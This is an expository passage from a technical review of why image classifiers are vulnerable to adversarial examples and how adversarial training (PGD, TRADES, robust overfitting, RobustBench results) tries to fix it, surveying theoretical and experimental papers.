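In experiments from 2013, perturbations made for one MNIST network also fooled another trained on different images. Shared features would explain this, because two networks trained on the same kind of data will learn many of the same useful patterns, and a perturbation that reverses one of them affects both networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation by training five network designs on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. They separately measured how often adversarial examples for that ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of each design. The designs that learned most from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often. Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they do not transfer to other networks and networks do not learn useful features from them.

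This suggests that high transfer rates point to features and low rates to bugs, but *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows why that diagnosis needs care. The paper reviews more than a hundred attacks designed to transfer and tests them under the same conditions, on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs at a radius of 16/255. The table gives the percentage of images that each network misclassified when the attack was developed using only the ResNet-50. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which have a quite different design.

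| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps, adjusted by gradients at nearby points (VMI-FGSM) | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 |
| GRA, a later gradient attack | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 |

Simply repeating the attack step makes the attack much stronger on the network used to build it and weaker on all the others, probably because the extra steps exploit peculiarities of that network. Methods that smooth the gradient avoid this and raise the transfer rate on ViT from 7.5 to as much as 46.3 per cent. The two networks are the same in all these rows, so a low transfer rate under one attack is weak evidence of how much they have in common. A high rate is better evidence, since an attack built on one network could hardly fool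 the other unless they shared a weakness.

### How much data robustness needs

Even if robust features are available, a network may have seen too few images to learn them accurately. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), using a model simple enough for exact results. An image has d entries, and its class y is 1 or −1. Entry i is y·θᵢ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. The learner has to estimate θ from n labelled examples. In the simplest case, every θᵢ is 1 or −1.

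An obvious method is to average y·x over the n examples to get a weight vector w, and to classify a new image by the sign of w·x. Each weight then equals θᵢ plus an error of typical size σ/√n. With d = 10,000, σ = 5 and a single example, the errors are typically five times as large as the θᵢ. The classifier is still almost never wrong, because the 10,000 errors have random signs and largely cancel out in the sum. The score w·x has the correct sign and a size of about 10,000, and it typically varies by about 2,550 from one new image to the next.

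An attacker can stop them from cancelling. If every entry may change by 0.25, the best attack moves each one against the sign of its weight, errors included, and lowers the score by

0.25 · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀₀₀₀|) ≈ 10,200

This removes the whole margin, so about half of all images fail. With four examples, the errors in the weights are half as large, so the attack removes only about 5,400 from the margin and fewer than 1 per cent of images fail.

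One example against four is a small gap, but it widens with the number of dimensions. The noise σ can grow in proportion to d^(1/4) and one example will still be enough for ordinary accuracy. For a radius ε that isn't tiny, Schmidt and colleagues prove that robust accuracy then needs a number of examples between

c · ε² · √d / log d  and  C · ε² · √d

where c and C are constants. Below the lower figure, every learning method has a robust error of about one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The classifier's vulnerability in this model is therefore no sign that someone trained it badly. One example contains enough information to be accurate but not enough to be robust.

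The size of the gap depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied images whose entries are only 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each entry to 1 or −1 first removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. They suggest that this is why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black and white. On CIFAR-10, a network they trained against attacks classified almost all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47 per cent of test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87 per cent of test images correctly. The difference of some 50 points between training and test accuracy under attack is what one would expect from too little training data. Later networks trained on far more images, many of them synthetic, have done considerably better.

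The same mechanism appears in regression, where the answer is a number. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) analyse a linear predictor that must find one informative direction among many irrelevant ones. The predictor always keeps some weight on the irrelevant directions in its training examples. This weight has only an average effect on a random test input, but an attacker can align a perturbation with it, so the predictor needs fewer training examples to reach low test error than to reach low sensitivity to attacks.

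Two results from 2026 seem at first to contradict all this. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, for any set of allowed perturbations. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved the same slightly earlier for the case where some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. Their guarantees depend on the VC dimension v of a class of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. To reach a robust error of α with probability 1 − δ in this case, it is enough to have about

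(v + log(1/δ)) / α

examples, times a constant. The best previous bound could grow exponentially with v.

These results do not contradict the Gaussian one, because they compare ordinary and robust learning on the hardest possible data. Linear classifiers of the kind in the Gaussian model have v = d, so for 10,000 dimensions the formula gives a minimum of 10,000 examples for both kinds of learning. The Gaussian data are far easier, which lets ordinary learning succeed with one example but helps robust learning less. Hanneke and Shaeiri contrast their result with the finding by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning needs extra examples on a specific distribution.

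Training against attacks roughly means choosing the single classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Earlier work had shown that this can fail however many examples there are, even for a class with v = 1. Montasser's explanation is that few of the classifiers one might get from different training samples are wrong at any fixed perturbation of a new image. But each may be wrong at some other perturbation of the same image, and an attacker can look for that perturbation after seeing the classifier. The new methods in both papers therefore train many classifiers on random subsets of the data and take a majority vote, since their errors rarely coincide.

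Low robust accuracy on test images could therefore come from relying on a single network, even when there is enough data. It is unclear how far this applies in practice. In the worst case, the number of training runs has to grow exponentially with v, and Montasser proves that this is unavoidable for some classes. The VC dimension of a large neural network also exceeds the size of its training set, so the formula gives no useful number for CIFAR-10.

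### Sixty-six million curves

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) tested whether scarce or badly labelled data fully explains a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples. They trained networks to classify 60-by-60-pixel images of curves by whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from 1,200 random numbers and computes the correct label, so there are no labelling errors and no limit on the amount of data.

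A standard network was trained on 66 million SineNet images, about 55 times as many as in ImageNet, with no image repeated. It classified 98.75 per cent of new images correctly. Of the images it misclassified, 53 per cent were hard cases, so close to the true boundary that a barely visible change to the curve would alter the correct answer, compared with 6 per cent of images in general.

A PGD attack on the pixels reduced the accuracy to 12.86 per cent with a perturbation of L2 length 0.15, which is very hard to see. Unlike the ordinary errors, these affected easy and hard images alike, including curves with a large, obvious loop. More data of the same kind had evidently not made the network robust.

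Kindermans and Staats then checked whether the attacked images still belonged to the distribution. They did not, because a curve-drawing program would never produce the faint pixel patterns that the attack adds. So they attacked the 1,200 numbers instead, redrew the curve and recomputed its label, which guaranteed that each new image belonged to the distribution and had the correct label. At the most effective attack strength, the network still classified 94.8 per cent of these images correctly. The size of a change to the numbers can't be compared directly with the size of a change to the pixels, but larger changes to the numbers did no more damage, because they often made the curve easier to classify.

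They also did the reverse and widened the training distribution. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to the pixels during training, so the network had to handle faint pixel patterns. Its accuracy under the original pixel attack rose from 12.86 to 92.84 per cent, which removed about 92 per cent of the errors. Most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary, on images that people also find difficult. Kindermans and Staats call such errors excusable.

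This is probably the clearest case of adversarial examples revealing something that training could fix. The network's design did not change and its labels were already perfect, but the training images contained no information about a region very close to them. That is a fault only if inputs in that region matter, and anyone who expects a little sensor noise would say they do.

In the same study, an attack with the same average change per pixel reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy to 88.52 per cent when the images were twice as high and twice as wide. Kindermans and Staats don't expect the method to work indefinitely as images get larger, because the space around them grows so fast, and they note that training with noise had helped much less on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also don't rule out fragile features, because a few errors far from the true boundary remained.

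### Stable networks that training does not find

A network could also have all the data it needs and still miss a better solution. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, prove that this can happen. They consider networks of ReLU units with a fixed number of layers and units, and tasks with two classes. For certain tasks and certain distributions of inputs, the following holds with high probability, provided that there is enough data:

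- Some network of the fixed size labels every training and validation point correctly.
- Every network of that size, however anyone trained it, gives a wrong answer very close to some of these points. The perturbation changes at most two entries of the input.
- A network of a different size is correct at all the points and everywhere in a small ball around each one.

The theorem uses the error-region definition, so it doesn't depend on borrowed labels. The data points are also well separated, meaning the true label doesn't change right next to any of them. Training against attacks cannot help, because the second statement covers every network of the given size. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the size of a stable network has to depend on the data, whereas practitioners usually fix it in advance. They say the successful but unstable network learns a feature that correlates well with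 the label but is unstable, much like the features Ilyas and colleagues describe.

The assumptions are strong. The tasks and distributions are specially constructed, and the distribution can depend on how small the perturbation has to be. The stable network is correct only within a radius that shrinks with the fourth power of the number of points, so ten times as much data makes the guaranteed ball 10,000 times smaller. "Enough data" is also a great deal. For hidden layers with N₁, N₂, … units, the number of training and validation points must be at least a constant times

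[ (N₁ + 1) · (N₂ + 1) · … ]^(3/2)

For two hidden layers of 200 units this is about 8 million, but for ten such layers it is about 3.5 × 10³⁴. Unless the unspecified constant is extremely small, no real dataset comes close to the figure for a deep network. The theorem shows that a network trained to be accurate can be unavoidably unstable even though a stable network exists. It doesn't show that this happens on CIFAR-10, and on the SineNet curves a network of the same size became far more stable once noise was added to its training images.

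### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can affect the same network, and the high dimension of image space may add to them, but the experiments suggest a different test for each cause.

| Cause | What it predicts | How to test for it | Would better training remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful but fragile features | Examples transfer, and a network can learn the real task from them | Train a fresh network on the perturbed images with their new labels | Not by reducing ordinary error. The data or the loss must discourage these features |
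| Bugs of one network | Examples fail on retrained copies and often disappear after a small crop or rotation | Train several copies from different random starts and compare their answers | Partly. Sharpness-aware minimisation and training against attacks both help |
| Memorised wrong labels | Robustness is good early in training and then collapses | Correct the labels, or stop training earlier | Yes |
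| Too few examples | Accuracy under attack is high on training images and much lower on test images | Train against attacks on larger and larger subsets | Yes, with more data. In theory, a vote among many networks may also help |
| No training data just outside the distribution | Pixel attacks succeed on easy images, but attacks limited to realistic changes mostly fail | Use a task with computable labels, and add noise in training | Largely, for small images. It gets harder as images grow |
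| A fixed network size that rules out stability | Every network of that size fails near some data points | Let the network grow with the dataset | No, not at that size |

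## Diagnosing vulnerability: causes in high-dimensional geometry

Image space has thousands of dimensions, and some researchers argue that this alone produces adversarial examples. If any classifier that makes a few errors must have an error close to almost every image, a low robustness score mainly reflects the ordinary error rate and the number of pixels, and is little further evidence about training. Several theorems have this form, but whether they apply to photographs depends on whether photographs meet their assumptions.

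### Two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), often cited as "Adversarial Spheres", studies a task where the true labels are never in doubt. Each input is a list of 500 numbers giving a random point on one of two spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere the point is on. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

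They then attacked it with PGD, pulling the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so each point they tried was an ordinary input with a known label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. These errors are adversarial examples under the error-region definition, and they lie within the data distribution. Neither borrowed labels nor a lack of training data just outside the distribution can explain them.

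The explanation is concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 when n is 500. Nearly all points are therefore within a few times 0.045 of the equator, whichever direction we call north. A polar cap with 1 per cent of the surface starts 98 per cent of the way up from the plane of the equator to the pole on an ordinary globe, but only 10 per cent of the way up in 500 dimensions, so almost every point on the sphere is close to it.

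A cap is also the best case, because no other region of the same size is further from the rest of the sphere on average. For any classifier that is right on a share p of the inner sphere, Gilmer and colleagues derive, up to a constant factor,

average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function used in randomised smoothing. With 1 per cent error and n = 500, the limit is about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. The sixty networks they trained, in three designs, all stayed close to this limit for as long as their error rates were high enough to measure.

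For this task, the error rate largely determines the distance to the nearest error. Training still matters because it determines whether there are any errors. One of the three designs squares the inputs to its hidden units, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable coefficients. The network classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited data, training found such a solution, and the network had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, more than 300 of the coefficients fell outside this range, but their effects cancelled out so well that the network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points.

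Gilmer and colleagues started this network at a perfect solution and trained it further on the usual average loss. That loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps the network was no longer perfect and had adversarial examples.

### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

Photographs do not lie on a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which are points in a cube. Suppose that the classifier assigns a class to at most half of the cube, and that images of this class are nowhere more than U times as densely packed as uniform noise. A random image of the class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

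1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

(This is the version that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give. The original has 2π in the exponent, but the inequality it is based on gives π.)

If U were 1, the images of a class would be as varied as random noise, and over 99 per cent of them would have an adversarial example within a distance of 1, which is small compared with the distance of 55 between opposite corners of the CIFAR-10 cube. But real classes are far more concentrated. If a class filled only a cube with sides of 0.1, U would be 10³⁰⁷², and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 47.

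The theorem also uses the original label to define an adversarial example, so some of these inevitable examples near a true class boundary would be classified correctly. Under L-infinity, the formula gives no guarantee at a radius of 8/255, even if U is 1.

Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubt that dimension is the main cause. They enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. The same change to every pixel is then b times as long in L2, and they prove that the best possible classifier is exactly as robust as before once perturbations are scaled by b. Yet ordinarily trained classifiers became much easier to fool as the images grew, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to "the weakness of the training process". Networks trained against attacks withstood perturbations twice as long when the images were twice as wide, as the proof predicts.

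Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, with digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without training against attacks. Since the dimensions are almost the same, they point to the greater variety of the photographs as an explanation.

Concentration can also be measured on real datasets. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, start from a general form of the theorem:

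adversarial risk at radius ε ≥ h(error rate, ε)

The quantity h is the smallest share of the data that can lie within ε of an error region of the given size. Earlier work searched for regions with as few images as possible within reach, using boxes as boundaries for L-infinity. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found much better regions by using flat boundaries. On Gaussian data, where the exact value of h is 84.13 per cent, their method gave 84.18 per cent.

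| Dataset and L-infinity radius | Size of the error region | Images within reach, 2019 | Images within reach, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | about 1% | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 5% | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | about 5% | 28.83% | 7.34% |

To see why the figures are low, suppose a classifier gets only the brightest 5 per cent of photographs wrong. A perturbation of 8/255 can raise a picture's average brightness by at most 8/255, so it can push only pictures just below the cut-off into the error region. Photographs vary a great deal in a few directions, such as brightness, and a flat boundary across such a direction has few images near it. Points on a high-dimensional sphere, by contrast, vary equally little in every direction.

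A CIFAR-10 classifier with 5 per cent error could in principle classify more than 93 per cent of images correctly throughout a ball of radius 8/255. The network whose failures Bartoldson and colleagues showed to people reached 73.71 per cent. Concentration does not explain that gap, or the total failure of ordinary networks at this radius. Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed an error region that contained 1 per cent of the digits and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59, while a real network with 0.7 per cent error had errors at an average distance of only 1.3.

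These calculations prove that a suitable error region exists, but Prescott and colleagues point out that there may be no training method that can produce a classifier with that region. Still, the calculations greatly weaken the argument that high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable for photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also calls the sphere theorem "a warning about geometry" and questions whether it explains practical adversarial examples by itself.

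Dimension still seems to matter in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested networks on the same photographs at several resolutions. As the resolution rose, each class took up an exponentially shrinking share of the space, the opposite of what the inevitability theorems require. But attacks still got easier, both for ordinary networks and for ones designed to be robust. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the interaction of geometry with the data or the architecture of the networks.

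### Errors in random noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) linked adversarial examples to an easily measured kind of error, without assuming anything about how photographs are distributed. Take one image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Suppose the noise does not change the true label, and all the classifier's errors near the image lie beyond a flat boundary at distance d.

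As with the flat boundary in randomised smoothing, the share μ of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong is Φ(−d/σ) in any number of dimensions, because only the noise component pointing straight at the boundary can carry the image across. This gives

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If the decision boundary is flat and 1 per cent of noisy copies of an image are misclassified at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, which is 2.33σ, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, where n is the number of input values. That is 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and about 39 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. On the larger image, the classifier withstands 99 per cent of random perturbations of length 39 but fails under a chosen one about 170 times shorter. With a flat boundary, each of these two facts follows from the other.

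Real decision boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they estimated the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies, and used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the formula's prediction. The CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted.

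The agreement can be rough, as it was for a photograph of a panda. When noise of length 31 was added to copies of the photograph, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1 per cent of them "miniature poodle". The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a different error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at a distance of 0.024.

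If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of all the copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. The networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to this limit.

Where the relation holds, a network's error rate in noise determines the distance to its nearest adversarial example, so there's no need to assume that the network has learned an especially strange concept. Keeping the nearest error 0.5 away, the usual L2 radius on CIFAR-10, requires a very low error rate. At σ = 0.1, the network could fail on only about three in 10 million noisy copies of an image.

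Training may still be at fault, because it can reduce error on noisy images, which a network can have even if it does very well on clean ones. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise. At σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9 per cent of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5 per cent of noisy test images. This gap resembles the one Schmidt and colleagues found between training and test accuracy under attack, and it likewise suggests too little training data.

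The relation also provides a check on defences that takes little computation. Several defences that only masked their gradients did no better in noise than an undefended network. However, a robust network can also fail the check: the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues withstands small perturbations but does no better in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network's decision boundary, which is not close to flat.

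### Networks that nobody has trained

Before training, a network's weights are random, so its decision boundary does not depend on the data or the loss. Researchers had already proved that random fully connected networks have adversarial examples. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, extended this result to convolutional networks, the standard design for images, which apply the same weights at every position.

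In Daniely's setting, each position of the input has d numbers, called channels. Applying the same rotation to the channels at every position gives a new input of the same length. Random weights have no preferred direction, so for the network the original input is like a random choice from its rotated versions. If the network gives each answer to a fair share of those versions, concentration of measure puts nearly all of them close to one with the other answer. The distance is at most about 1/√d of the input's length, and shorter for typical inputs. A colour photograph has only three channels, which is too few for the theorem to guarantee anything useful.

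Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the distance to about 1/√N of the input's length, where N is the total number of input values, and proved that a single gradient step finds the adversarial example with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The network has two classes, and the sign of its output determines its answer. The idea of the proof is that, with high probability:

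1. The output has a size of at most a, a constant that does not grow with the input.
2. The gradient with respect to the input has a length of at least C, another constant.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.

Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign. This distance stays the same as N grows, while the length of the input grows like √N. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how much their width can increase, smooth units instead of ordinary ReLUs, and again more channels than a photograph has.

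These theorems make vulnerability weaker evidence of bad training, and they are a reason not to blame the dataset too quickly. If a network is vulnerable before it has seen any data, the weakness may be one that training failed to remove rather than one the network learned. But a random network's answers are unrelated to the true labels, so the theorems apply only to the prediction-change definition. They also don't show that the weakness survives training, and networks trained against attacks lose much of it.

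### The images that a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation that depends on the network as well as on the image space. For each class c, they consider all the images that the network assigns to it with high confidence:

{ x in [0,1]ᴰ : probability of class c given x > 0.9 }

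They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. It includes far more than photographs, since a network may assign a 90 per cent probability of "cat" to a picture of static. To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and change it step by step along the gradient that raises the probability of the class, keeping every pixel value within the valid range, until the probability passes 0.9.

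Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. It uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the samples vary along them:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. The second measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than m times the first for a fraction m^(−d) of samples, so the two distances are almost equal when d is large. This method needs exponentially many samples to be accurate, and with fewer it gives only a lower bound.

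The table gives the participation ratios. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

| Network | Values per image | Images the network accepts | Photographs of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images, "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| ImageNet, standard training | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
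| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The second measure gives at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network, about 150 for the most robust ones, and 20 to 24 for photographs. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks classify exponentially many images as "cat" that people would not. If a class takes up nearly all the directions in image space, any other image should be close to it, so an attack needs to make only a small change.

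CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so the set for each caption consisted of all images whose match with it scored at least 0.6. Real photographs score only about 0.3 for a simple caption, and noise about 0.25. Even with this strict threshold, the samples looked like noise. The set for a string of random letters had the same dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom", so the size of the set has little to do with the meaning of the caption. The problem is therefore not limited to networks trained on class labels.

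Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower dimensions, although they weren't trained for this. ImageNet networks showed the same correlation. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, a few samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions were recognisable. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07 per cent, samples for deer, dog and horse, with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140, looked like the animals. A network with a robust accuracy of 43.21 per cent, whose ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, produced no recognisable samples.

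Earlier theories concerned the dimension of image space, which is fixed, or the dimension of the data, which is low. The dimension that Salvatore and colleagues measure differs more than tenfold between networks with the same inputs and task, so if it causes adversarial examples, training can help reduce them.

However, gradient ascent from noise finds the members of the set that are easiest to reach from noise, which aren't a fair sample. These images may keep much of the noise they started with. By the same formula, a million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the standard network. That figure may therefore describe the starting images more than the shape of the set.

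Salvatore and colleagues also found that the lower the dimension, the further the samples had moved from their starting points. They present this as a second confirmed prediction, but it is not independent of the first, because samples that barely move keep the high dimension of the noise. The distances do show that noise is very close to every class in a standard network. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter and correlated strongly with those from noise.

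The correlation with robustness does not establish a cause either, since training against attacks could lower the dimension and improve robustness separately. The causal argument comes from a toy model in which the accepted images form a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in the D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

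where R is the ellipsoid's average radius (the root mean square). Each missing dimension adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

That is still a distance of about 7, while the largest perturbation allowed at 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74. The toy model predicts the right trend, but the errors it predicts are farther away than the ones attacks find. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone does not determine distance. A tiny ball around a single photograph has all 3,072 dimensions, yet it is far from almost every other image.

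## Training against attacks and counting the cost

The most direct way to make a network less vulnerable is to attack it during training and teach it the correct labels for the images the attack produces. This is called adversarial training, and nearly all networks with high robustness scores were trained this way. But adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary photographs, and researchers disagree about why.

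### A minimum of a maximum

Ordinary training looks for parameters w that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each image with the largest loss anywhere in its norm ball:

minimise over w: (1/n) · Σ [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of loss(w, xᵢ + r, yᵢ) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on the network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. If the whole expression came close to zero, no perturbation within the radius could fool the network on a training image, whatever attack produced it. The method uses the original image's label yᵢ for the perturbed image, as the robustness score does.

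In practice the two parts alternate:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Run projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current network to find a damaging perturbation for each image. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the perturbed images.
4. Move the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.
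5. Take the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the network has changed.

The third step treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the parameters. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the perturbation exactly maximises it. Neither condition quite holds, since ReLU networks have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

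Adversarial training needs large networks because separating whole balls takes a more complicated decision boundary than separating single points. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same class, even though ordinary training of the same networks worked. For CIFAR-10 they used a network ten times wider than the standard design. It classified 95.2 per cent of test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3 per cent after adversarial training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8 per cent.

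### TRADES

Robust error is the sum of the clean error and the share of images that the network gets right but an attacker could break. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave each part its own term in the loss and called the method TRADES. The usual version is

loss(w, x, y) + β · max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of KL( P(x), P(x + r) )

where P(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives the classes, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two such lists differ. It is zero when they are identical, so the attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image. At the image itself there is no slope to follow.

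The first term rewards the true label on the original image, and the second rewards the same answer nearby, whether or not that answer is correct. The second term is in effect the prediction-change definition written as a loss, and a constant classifier would reduce it to zero. The weight β sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255:

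| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

On MNIST, with a radius of 0.1, the same increase in β cost only a quarter of a percentage point of clean accuracy.

Both methods require a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues measure it in forward passes, each of which computes the network's output once. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three passes, one for the output and two for the gradient. A ten-step attack takes about 20, because each step needs two, one for the output and one for the gradient with respect to the image. The rest of the TRADES calculation brings the total to 27, nine times as many as an ordinary training step.

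### Robust overfitting

The test error of ordinary networks usually keeps falling, or at least does not rise, during very long training, even after they fit every training label. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that with adversarial training, test error under attack can rise. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked this error. It fell to 43.2 per cent shortly after the 100th pass through the data, when the training schedule first reduced the step size, then climbed to 51.4 per cent by the end, while the loss under attack on the training images kept falling.

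Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and they found it on four datasets under both L2 and L-infinity attacks. On ImageNet, at an L-infinity radius of 4/255, the error under attack rose from a low of 62.7 per cent to an average of 85.5 per cent over the last five training passes.

The simplest remedy is to stop early. With early stopping, the original method of Mądry and colleagues reached an error of 43.2 per cent, about the same as the 43.4 per cent reported for TRADES. TRADES had itself depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its error rose from 44.1 to 50.6 per cent. Much of what had looked like progress in the loss function was therefore a matter of when training stopped. (They picked the stopping point using the test images, which flatters the result a little.)

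Penalizing large weights, masking parts of the images and blending pairs of images did no better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did, although the results varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next. So two scores for the same network design, data and training method can differ by eight points just because one run was longer, and that difference is larger than the gap between many published defences.

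### From 44 to 75 per cent

The main record of progress is the RobustBench leaderboard, which uses AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 44 per cent for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 71.07 per cent for that of Peng and colleagues in 2023 and 73.71 per cent for that of Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a 2024 network by Amini and colleagues as the leaderboard's most robust entry, with 75.28 per cent. The leaderboard had no networks newer than 2024 when Bunzel used it, so someone may have done better since.

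Much of the improvement came from synthetic images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but a generative model trained on them can produce millions more. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, with about seven synthetic images for every real one. Another of their networks was trained only on synthetic images and still scored 71.7 per cent under AutoAttack and 93.27 per cent on unaltered test images.

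Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the contributions by training 320 networks with different settings. They fitted a statistical model that predicted a network's AutoAttack accuracy from its settings alone. Synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of parameters were the most useful predictors. The choice between TRADES and the original loss made a considerable difference without synthetic images, but when they were added it mattered less and network size mattered more.

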